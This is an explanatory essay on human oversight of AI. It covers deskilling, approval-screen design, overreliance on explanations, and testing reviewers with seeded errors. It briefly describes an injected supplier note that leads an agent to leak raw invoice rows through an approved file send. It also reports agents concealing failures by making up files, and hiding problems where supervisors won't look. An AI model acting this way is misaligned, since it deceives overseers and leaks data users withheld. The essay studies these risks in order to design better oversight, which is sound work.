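In 1983, the claim that skills fade rested on studies of industrial operators and general research on memory. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a similar claim on doctors in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can now mark suspicious spots on the video. The study examined how doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it.

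The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before AI came into routine use with those done without it in the three months after. As Sánchez reports, the 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In remarks published by The Hospitalist, the researchers said the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

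It may, but the study's design can't rule out other explanations. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The researchers were surprised that detection rates fell further at centres where they had started higher, but a rate that is high partly by luck tends to fall anyway.

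A later Norwegian trial tested for the same effect and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

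| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's performance differed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced doctors had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the AI.

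Both results may be right. The Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 mm, and in an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, much of the benefit of AI came from small adenomas. A doctor who had stopped searching for the smallest growths could therefore do worse on the Polish measure but not on the Norwegian one. The experienced Norwegians also found no more with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. For now, it is reasonable to worry that experts lose skill after a few months of AI use, though one study supports this and another counts against it.

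The payments office can run a similar test. Every few months, the clerk processes a batch of invoices without the AI, and the manager compares the errors with those in earlier batches. If the clerk has plenty of time and still does worse than a year ago, lack of practice is a likely explanation.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people unprepared to supervise it. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues extend this argument to AI agents. They argue that supervising an agent itself wears away the abilities that supervision needs ("oversight degrades the overseer"), and that the agents may then learn from their weakened supervisors.

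They argue that because an agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, the user begins to rely on shortcuts. With less practice, the user gets worse at gathering evidence and questioning conclusions. Developers may then treat the user's approvals as a sign of success and train later versions of the agent on them. Tired users approve a version that writes confident, easily skimmed summaries more often than one that states what is uncertain, so training favours the confident version, and users check even less carefully in the next round.

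The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Step | Evidence that Mitchell and colleagues offer |
|---|---|
| Users rely on shortcuts | Research on experienced developers who supervise coding agents |
| Skills weaken with AI use | The Polish colonoscopy study, an experiment on essay writing, and users' own accounts |
| Weaker skills make people worse at supervising agents | Inference from older research on automation |
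| Careless approvals shape later agents | None directly; they call the loop "potential" |

The first step is the best supported. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests. The essay experiment, co-authored by Pattie Maes, found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence, and brain connectivity while writing an essay is only distantly related to the ability to spot a forged invoice.

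The essay writers and endoscopists in the studies of skill loss were doing a task with help, not approving what an AI had done. A clerk who compares each invoice with the purchase order practises most of the relevant skill all day. Clerks lose it once they have stopped opening the invoices. It would be more accurate to say that rubber-stamping erodes the overseer's skill, at least until someone measures careful reviewers over time and finds that they decline too.

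The last step is plausible, because developers train models on human feedback and people tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them. Mitchell and colleagues also point to research in which agents concealed failures, for example by making up files. They suggest that an agent able to predict what a supervisor won't inspect could hide problems there. It would be hard for anyone outside the company that trained a particular agent to establish whether approvals by tired users had made it worse.

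Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This shows that the new task is harder but leaves open whether people can learn it. Their stronger reply is that agents are changing so fast that what users learn about one version's typical mistakes may not apply to the next.

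They also list things a manager could monitor, such as whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes are higher. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people adjust their behavior to whatever is measured. A clerk who knows that the company records reading time can leave each payment open for 20 seconds without reading it.

### Reviewers who did catch errors

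Some reviewers still override wrong recommendations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines staff who answered calls about suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A computer model gave each case a risk score to help them decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong than when it was right, even where they had an incentive to agree because overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

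In a 2026 test, according to the UK AI Security Institute's own report, a human reviewer stopped a harmful code change.

A third case involves AI agents that use websites. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern (a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing their data). Twenty-two people did half of the tasks themselves. For the other half, they watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator and could pause or skip the rest if they disagreed with the agent.

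Tang and colleagues report that supervision improved avoidance in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their own figures show an improvement in ten, a tie at 100% in four and a decline in two. Supervisors don't deserve all the credit for the ten improvements either. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator had avoided the manipulation without help in 11 of the 16 tasks, including six of those ten. A participant could do well in those 11 tasks by letting the agent carry on, without noticing the manipulation.

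The remaining five tasks are more informative because Operator had stopped to ask for confirmation during them. The table shows the share of participants who avoided the manipulation.

| Manipulation | Working alone | Supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
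| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Only about ten people did each task in each condition, so one person's result can change these figures by about ten percentage points, but the first two differences are still large. Participants almost always examined the agent's actions when it explicitly asked them to, and otherwise tended to accept them. Caution also improved their results, because skipping the rest of a task counted as avoiding the manipulation. Stopping does little harm on an invented shopping site, but suppliers would soon complain if a clerk stopped payments as freely.

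Supervising an agent did not make people better at noticing manipulation. They reported noticing none in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, including one who said, "I did not even see other ones."

These cases differ from the failures in many ways, so any explanation of why these reviewers did better is partly guesswork. The most plausible one is that they had information of their own to compare with the AI's output. The child-welfare staff had heard the caller describe the child's situation, while the risk score came from administrative records. The professionals in the hiring experiment had only the facts the AI had already used. Cigna's doctors could have opened the patients' files, but they could submit 50 denials at once without doing so.

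Separate information is not enough, since the radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and still followed bad advice. Rating a mammogram takes judgement, and a reviewer who is unsure can easily talk themselves into the AI's answer. Errors that contradict a plain fact are easier to catch. When one of Tang and colleagues' websites added an extra item to the shopping cart, 70% of the people working alone noticed and corrected it, because they knew they had wanted one item and could see two.

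The clerk is in a similar position for some errors but not others. An £80,000 payment to a stationery shop conflicts with what the clerk already knows, but the clerk has nothing to compare a familiar supplier's new account number with unless the screen shows the old one beside it.

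## Design the approval screen

Showing a supplier's old account number beside the new one is a small change to a screen, but it lets the clerk compare the two. Most decisions about an approval screen are of this kind. The designer chooses which facts to show the reviewer and how to arrange them, whether to show the AI's answer before or after the reviewer gives their own, and how much effort approval takes.

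### Show more than the next step

An approval prompt usually describes only the agent's next action, which can look harmless. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), an agent is reconciling a company's supplier invoices, and the user has told it to give the outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a supplier's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The reviewer can't tell from the request that the file contains the data the user wanted to withhold.

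Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier steps. Sending a file to a forbidden recipient would be a local violation, which is visible in the request itself.

To find out what reviewers need to see, they recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 requests from an agent, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests concerned e-mail and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and half of them violated the user's instructions. Twenty volunteers used each of four screens:

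- The **plain prompt** gave a short description of the action.
- The **exact action** screen added the details of the command, such as the file and the recipient.
- The **log** added the user's original instructions and a full list of what the agent had done, in order of time.
- The **ledger** contained the same facts as the log, but arranged them around the combined consequence of the request and the steps before it.

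| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the plain prompt approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the plain prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 between the log and the ledger, so most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. A designer with time for only one change should add the missing facts to the screen rather than work on their arrangement.

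The gain from rearranging the facts is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, after adjusting for differences such as task type and workflow length. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference. The evidence that it saved time is slightly stronger. Volunteers decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds.

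Legitimate approvals fell slightly with each addition. The adjusted difference between the ledger and the log was 1.7 points, but the interval includes a loss of more than ten points. Some of the drop in unsafe approvals may therefore reflect greater suspicion rather than better judgement. Signal-detection analysis can help separate the two.

### State the consequence and let the reviewer check it

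The ledger follows four design principles, each of which addresses something that goes wrong in the invoice example.

The approval screen should first restate what the user asked for. If the instruction was to send summary totals only, the top of the screen should quote it word for word. Otherwise, the reviewer has to judge the AI's request against their memory of an instruction they may have given an hour ago, or that somebody else gave.

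The approval screen should show the exact action, including the tool, the file and the recipient. These details should come from a separate monitoring program's record, because an agent's own description of its work may be wrong or misleading. If any of them change after the reviewer has approved, the system has to check again. Otherwise the agent could send a different file from the one the reviewer approved.

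The third is to combine the request with its history. Just above the buttons, the ledger shows that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. The log contained both facts, but they were several entries apart, so the reader had to connect them. The ledger does not mark the request as breaking the rules, so the reviewer still has to compare the consequence with the instruction.

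The fourth is to make every claim checkable. The screen highlights the two events that support the statement, and the reviewer can open them. If the monitor lacks part of the history, the screen should show the gap so that the reviewer doesn't assume all is well.

A payments screen could follow the same principles. It could start with the company's rule, for instance that it pays only for goods received and only to the account on the supplier's record. Below that, it would show the amount and account number from the instruction that will go to the bank, not from the AI's summary. Next, it would show a sentence such as "This would send £7,300 to an account that first appeared on this invoice", with links to the invoice and the supplier's record. A clerk who reads that sentence knows what to check, even with only a few seconds to decide.

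One sentence may not be enough for a long chain of events, because compressing a long history leaves something out. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. These numbers are too small to show that the ledger fails in such cases, but Hossain and colleagues suggest adding a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for them.

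The statement also has to be true, as the researchers made sure it was in the study with volunteers. In a separate test, the monitor had to find the violations by itself. It flagged 107 of 120, missed seven, and marked the other six as lacking enough evidence to judge. It also raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions. A reviewer who relies on the statement could miss the same violations as the monitor, much as the breast-screening readers missed cancers that the AI had not marked. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should show people wrong or incomplete statements and measure whether they notice. Until that is done, nobody knows how much protection the links provide.

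### How long a proper screen takes

The clerk has two hours to check 400 payments, or 18 seconds for each, which is close to the 16.3 seconds that volunteers spent on the plain prompt. At the 33.2 seconds they spent with the ledger, the payments would take about 3.7 hours. The real total would probably be higher. The 33.2 seconds is a median, so it gives little indication of how long the slowest checks take, and the volunteers had all the evidence on one screen, whereas the clerk may have to telephone the warehouse.

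Using the better screen for only as many payments as fit into two hours would be a poor compromise. The clerk would reach about 217 of the 400. If the clerk caught 76% of the errors in those payments, as the volunteers did with the ledger, that would be 41% of all errors, compared with 45% if the clerk used the plain prompt on every payment.

The company therefore has to pay for more time or choose which payments get the full screen. In this example, the extra 1.7 hours would cost about £34 a day, while each percentage point added to the catch rate saves £40 a day with the original AI. Choosing the payments costs less than adding time if the company can tell which ones are risky, for instance because the bank details have changed.

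False rejections may cost far more than the clerk's time. The volunteers who used the ledger refused 14.2% of legitimate requests. A clerk who did the same would hold up about 56 correct payments a day, which would cost around £5,600 at £100 each, while the errors caught would save only about £3,000. A real clerk would probably refuse fewer correct payments, because half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe and only 2% of the payments are wrong. But when nearly every proposal is correct, a small rise in false rejections can cancel out a large rise in errors caught. A third button could let the clerk hold a payment for a day and send a question to the warehouse, so that a mistaken suspicion need not lead to a late fee.

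### Why an explanation can make people check less

Many AI systems can write a few sentences to justify a recommendation. For a payment, the system might write, "The supplier is well established and the amount is consistent with earlier orders." These reasons seem likely to help a reviewer make a better decision.

Researchers led from Harvard Business School tested this with real decisions (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*). In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. They decided whether each entry was good enough for the next round. They made some of the 3,002 decisions alone and the rest with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, shown either by itself or with a written rationale.

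Screeners with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations, especially recommendations to reject an entry. Adding rationales increased agreement further but did not improve decisions compared with recommendations alone. Screeners agreed more often when the rationales were more persuasive and more consistent across criteria. Lane and colleagues conclude that screeners use a rationale's coherence as a shortcut for judging whether the advice is good.

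*The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the rationales made no significant difference on objective criteria, which people could check against facts in the application. On criteria that called for personal judgement, screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. This was true of both the 72 experts and the 156 community volunteers. The payments explanation above is persuasive in the same way. "Consistent with earlier orders" sounds like a finding, but the clerk has no obvious way to disprove it.

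*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in the latest version of the research, AI recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. The rationales discouraged screeners from overruling bad advice, and screeners rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have let through. The 2025 abstract had reported that both forms of AI help beat unaided screening. In both versions, adding explanations increased compliance without improving the result. The standard of quality was the experts' opinion, since no one can yet know which projects would have succeeded.

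Medicine may have a similar problem. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study that tested AI advice on primary-care doctors and lay people. The study found that adding explanations could do more harm than good in some situations.

Explanations do help under certain conditions. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) propose that people decide whether to rely on an AI partly by weighing the effort and benefits of doing the task themselves, using the explanation to check the AI, or accepting its answer. In their experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard to do without them. When the explanations were hard to understand, people used them less and relied on the AI too much. A bonus for doing the task properly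 also reduced over-reliance.

Designers can therefore test an explanation by asking whether it helps the user find out that the AI is wrong. If the screen says "Matches purchase order 4471, line 3" and shows that line beside the invoice, the clerk doesn't have to search for it and can see a mismatch immediately. A paragraph about the supplier's good record doesn't help the clerk check the invoice, and only makes it easier to stop checking. The ledger's statement about the raw invoice rows helps in the same way as the purchase order reference, because it leads the clerk straight to the evidence.

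One proposal is to withhold the AI's recommendation and list the evidence for and against each option, so that the reviewer has to weigh it. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested this and found that it did not significantly improve decisions and that participants paid limited attention to the evidence. Reviewers could also scroll past a balanced list on an approval screen, so it is better to show the one or two facts most likely to reveal an error.

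### Ask for the reviewer's own answer first

A designer might hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has given one, since people stay close to an answer they have already seen. This is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface feature that makes people think before accepting the AI's advice. Other forms make the reviewer wait for the advice or ask for it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues for such features and reports that they can reduce over-reliance on AI. The idea is that people who must answer first have to look at the evidence and form a view, which they can then revise after seeing the AI's recommendation.

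A trial published in November 2026 found no such benefit. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half listened, gave their own answer and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers.

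Everyone learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. The researchers then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block, they also showed a picture of the sound wave from a different recording than the one being played, as a further hint that something was broken.

Participants' accuracy fell along with the AI's, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They resisted some of the bad advice, since following all of it would have given them a score of zero at the end. Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block it was associated with lower accuracy (52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first). This was the opposite of the study's hypothesis.

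Before participants saw the AI's recommendation, their accuracy did not change significantly from block to block, even with the mismatched pictures. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so everyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one that was already on the screen.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants became less confident in their own first answers, although these were as good as before, and their trust in the AI declined more slowly. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse. When asked directly, 18 said they had noticed a change in the system.

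It is unusual for an AI's accuracy to fall from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and all participants saw the blocks in the same order. Doctors would also normally know more about a patient than age group, sex and where the stethoscope was placed. The sessions took place in 2023 and 2024, but the age of the technology matters less than usual because the researchers set the recommendations by hand. The result for the last block depends on ten recordings and 24 people per group, which is too little evidence to conclude that answering first does harm. A safer conclusion is that answering first cannot be relied on to protect people from wrong recommendations that are presented confidently.

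The order may matter more in other kinds of work. Time (2026) reports research in which people who had enough time did worse if they consulted an AI early, partly because they settled on its framing of the question. Those who consulted it after thinking the question through engaged more deeply with opposing views. In that task, people could combine their own ideas with the AI's, whereas participants classifying heart sounds as normal or abnormal had to choose between their own judgment and the AI's when they disagreed with it.

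That suggests a way to use cognitive forcing in the payments office. For selected payments, the clerk could type the amount and the last four digits of the account number from the original invoice before seeing the AI's reading. The software would hold the payment if the two readings differed. The clerk would not have to choose between them, which is the step where the heart-sound participants deferred to the AI. To resolve a mismatch, someone else could check the invoice, or the clerk could recheck it later without knowing which reading was whose. This would catch misread figures but not a forged invoice, because the clerk would copy the fraudster's account number from it.

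### Put the effort where it produces a check

Extra effort on a screen is often called friction, whether it is a delay, a second confirmation, a box to tick or a question to answer. Not all of it makes the reviewer look at evidence. A five-second delay before the "approve" button works would add 33 minutes to the clerk's day over 400 payments, without requiring the clerk to check anything. Typing four digits from the supplier's record takes about as long, but the clerk has to open the record to do it.

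By the reasoning of Vasconcelos and colleagues, the simplest improvement is often to make checking easier. If the invoice and purchase order open side by side with the payment, the clerk has less reason to skip them. Rejecting a payment should be easy too. The clerk can choose a reason from a short list and add a comment if necessary, instead of filling in a form.

The screen should also make some payments harder to approve than others. If the clerk has to type something for every payment, they will soon do it without thinking, and a £12 parcel of envelopes will take as long to approve as an £80,000 transfer. A changed bank account, a new supplier or an unusually large sum justifies the extra step. A button that approves 50 payments at once may be reasonable for small, regular bills, but the company should then record that it allowed them under a standing rule. It should not record 50 separate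 human decisions, which is in effect what Cigna's system did.

Better screens are also more tiring. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers rated the workload at 27.3 with the plain prompt and 43.0 with the ledger. They made only 12 decisions in sessions of about 20 minutes, and nobody has shown that a person could stay as careful through 400 payments, or on the same screen six months later.

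### Make the review work bearable

How long people can keep reviewing well depends partly on the work itself. In Faas and colleagues' study, the eight university tutors had to review at least five of the AI learning assistant's conversations with students each week. After six weeks, they described the task as boring and tiring. The researchers then made six changes, which the tutors used for about the last three weeks of the course.

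| Change | What it allowed | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choosing which conversations to review, for example by length | Among the most valued; made the work less monotonous |
| Peer sharing | Posting a conversation with a comment for the other tutors | Among the most valued; gave tutors a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Receiving comments on their own reviews | Valued, but tutors wanted comments more often |
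| Revised assistant | Seeing the AI behave differently after their feedback | Valued, but it happened only once |
| Save for later | Setting a conversation aside | Little discussed; one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Correcting a misunderstanding directly | Helped some tutors intervene precisely, but students could not reply |

Before the sharing feature existed, tutors shared anonymised conversations with each other through private channels. An approval screen for a team could offer the same kind of sharing with a button that sends a doubtful case to a colleague. The button would help reviewers with difficult payments and give the company a record of which cases they find hard.

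The filter would need more caution in a payments office. The students had 2,493 exchanges with the assistant, far more than eight tutors could read, so it did little harm if tutors picked the interesting ones. Someone who must approve every payment cannot skip the dull ones. Two tutors suggested grouping similar conversations, which would suit the payments office better. If the screen shows all of one supplier's invoices together, the clerk has more variety from one group to the next and is more likely to notice a bill that appears twice. However, the group should not have a single "approve" button.

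The questionnaire results were less encouraging than the discussions. After the changes, all but one tutor gave higher ratings for mastery, which covered whether they understood the task and felt they did it well. However, all but one rated their connection to other people the same or lower, even though they had praised the sharing feature. Faas and colleagues suggest the feature may have made tutors more aware of the contact they lacked. The study had no comparison group, so we can't infer much from either result about what a similar screen would do elsewhere.

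Tutors still doubted whether their reviews mattered after the assistant was revised, one of two remaining problems that no screen could have fixed. One tutor, who was not bothered by the hours, called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". A payments screen can tell a clerk that a rejected invoice was a duplicate only if someone investigates the rejection and records what they found. Telling the clerk would reward the catch and teach them what to look for.

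The other problem was that nobody had decided what a good answer from the assistant looked like. Tutors disagreed, for example, about whether it should give a struggling student a strong hint or a weak one. One tutor realised that they had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. The tutors asked for a common standard, partly for fairness. Faas and colleagues point out that an interface can display a standard and show reviewers where they differ, but someone with authority has to set the standard.

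The clerk faces the same difficulty with an invoice that is £12 higher than the purchase order because the supplier added a delivery charge. If the company has no rule about delivery charges, one clerk will approve it and another will reject it, and nobody can say which of them is wrong.

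## Test whether the reviewer catches errors

Once the company has decided whether a £12 delivery charge makes an invoice wrong, it can count how many wrong payments the clerk stops. The software already records the share of proposals the clerk approves, but that share is a poor guide to how many errors get through.

Suppose the clerk approves 97% of the 400 payments each day and rejects the other 12. Those 12 could include all eight wrong payments and four good ones, or they could all be good payments. The table uses the earlier costs: £500 for each wrong payment that goes out, £100 for each false rejection and £40 a day in wages.

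| | First clerk | Second clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong payments rejected, out of 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Correct payments rejected, out of 392 | 4 | 12 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 0% |
| False rejection rate | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| Daily value of the approval step | £3,560 gained | £1,240 lost |

A manager needs both the catch rate (the share of wrong proposals rejected) and the false rejection rate (the share of correct ones rejected), because a clerk who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

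The false rejection rate is easier to measure because there are only 12 rejections a day, so someone can investigate each one. Missed errors are much harder to find because they are among the approvals. If the clerk catches six of the eight errors and rejects four good payments, the other two errors are among 390 approved payments, and an auditor would have to check about 195 of them to find one.

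*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with tests of whether people detect wrong outputs. A checklist is easy to complete and can establish that a reviewer had training and a stop button, but not whether the reviewer stops wrong outputs. Tests can establish that, but they take time and expertise, and the results may not carry over to another workplace.

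### Plant errors with known answers

The easiest test for the payments office is to mix seeded errors, which are proposals known to be wrong, in with the real proposals. The company knows how many it planted, so it can calculate the catch rate without searching through the approvals.

The seeded errors should resemble the mistakes the AI makes. The company can take an old invoice for £1,300 and have the screen propose £7,300, or submit a paid bill again under a new number. It should also plant omissions, such as a credit note that the AI failed to deduct. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of the factual errors.

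The choice of planted errors can determine the test's result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in code that an AI agent wrote for 36 people. Participants fixed one defect 75% of the time and another only 8%, a difference the researchers had not noticed in their pilot. A company that planted only easy duplicates could report an excellent catch rate even if its clerk missed every forged bank account.

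Seeded errors should also be rare and appear at unpredictable times. Three a day would give 60 in 20 working days and take the clerk about a minute a day.

None of the false invoices may take effect. The software has to give each one a mark the clerk can't see, and remove the invoice after the clerk's decision but before the payment file goes to the bank. A separate check on the file should block any that get through, and the company should test both safeguards with one-penny payments first. The company also has to keep the false invoices out of its accounts. A careful clerk may telephone the supplier about a suspicious bill, so someone must be available to tell the clerk it is a test before the call.

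The company should tell staff that tests occur and what it will do with the results, but not when the tests will happen. If staff discover secret tests, they may stop trusting their manager and treat every odd invoice as a trick. Punishing staff for individual misses would give them a reason to warn each other about the tests or to reject anything unusual.

### How many seeded errors are enough

If the clerk catches 45 of 60 seeded errors, the catch rate is 75%, but a different 60 might have given a different result. The 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, is about 63% to 84%. The interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of tests, so halving its width takes about four times as many. With 180 caught out of 240, it would be 69% to 80%. At three tests a day, the 180 additional tests would take another 60 working days.

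The average may hide a serious weakness in catching one type of error. Suppose the clerk caught 38 of 40 duplicates and misread amounts, but only 7 of 20 changed bank details. The overall catch rate is still 75%, but the rate for changed bank details is 35%, with an interval from 18% to 57%. If those are the expensive errors, the company should plant more of them instead of adding equally to every type.

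These intervals treat each seeded error as an independent test. If the clerk is tired for a whole week, the results for errors seeded that week are likely to be similar, so the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals show.

### Better judgement or just more rejections

When a new screen raises both the catch rate and the false rejection rate, designers can use signal detection theory to estimate how much of the change comes from better judgement. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using the theory to study human oversight of AI.

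The theory assumes that each payment leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong payments tend to seem more suspicious than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects everything above a certain level of suspicion, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion catches more errors and also rejects more good payments. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. It does not depend on where the reviewer sets the criterion. The formula is:

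**d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)**

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who rejects wrong and correct payments equally often has a d′ of 0.

The approval-screen study by Hossain and colleagues provides counts for a worked example. In that study, the ledger screen stated the combined consequence of the agent's actions.

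| Screen | Unsafe requests rejected | Legitimate requests rejected | Calculation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 54 of 120 (45.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | −0.126 − (−1.383) | 1.26 |
| Ledger | 91 of 120 (75.8%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 0.701 − (−1.073) | 1.77 |

Volunteers who used the ledger were more willing to reject requests, but they also seem to have been better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. If people with the plain prompt had kept their d′ of 1.26 but been as willing to reject as the ledger group, they would have stopped about 69 unsafe requests. The ledger group stopped 91. By this estimate, about 15 of the 37 additional rejections came from greater willingness to reject and 22 from better judgement.

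This is only an illustration. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, so the 240 decisions per screen are not independent, and pooling them hides differences between people. Even if they were independent, the 95% interval for the difference in d′ would run from about zero to 1.1.

A perfect score also causes a problem, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. A common correction replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of tests. A clerk who catches 20 errors out of 20 then counts as having caught 97.5%.

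### When errors are rare

People tend to miss things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by 1.80 standard deviations, meaning they needed much more evidence before reporting a target. Their sensitivity did not change reliably (a difference of 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.37). Smaller studies reported larger shifts in the criterion, so the average shift may be exaggerated.

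A catch rate measured when errors are common is therefore a poor guide to everyday work. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, whereas only 2% of the clerk's payments are wrong. If the clerk had the ledger group's d′ of 1.77 but rejected only 1% of correct payments because errors are rare, the clerk would catch about 29% of the errors, compared with the volunteers' 76%. Some of the earlier calculations assumed a 75% catch rate with only 1% of correct payments rejected, which requires a d′ of 3.0. That may be realistic for a plain mismatch between two numbers on the same screen, but less so for a well-made forgery.

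Most of this research is on people searching pictures for letters, weapons or tumours. Checking payments involves reading and comparing documents, so the effect may be larger or smaller.

Seeded errors counteract the low-prevalence effect by making errors more common, which helps the company but complicates the measurement. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which students searched for rare letters and were shown extra displays that contained a target. In one experiment, the share of real targets that students found rose from 68% to 76%, without a significant rise in false alarms. The extra displays helped even when students got no feedback on them, which suggests that they helped mainly by making targets seem more common.

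When the researchers planted only one of the letters in the extra displays, students became no better at finding the other. A clerk who keeps meeting seeded duplicates may therefore get better at spotting duplicates but not at spotting changed bank details. The measured catch rate would then overstate how well the clerk catches types of error that the company did not seed.

With the original AI, seeding three errors a day raises the share of wrong payments only from 2.0% to 2.7%. With the improved AI, which makes one error a day, seeding raises the share from 0.25% to about 1%, so the clerk sees four times as many errors as without seeding. This is acceptable if the company plans to keep seeding, because the clerk will keep working under the test conditions. If it stops after a month, the catch rate will probably fall.

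The rate at which reviewers catch errors might fall quickly. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible agent failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive.

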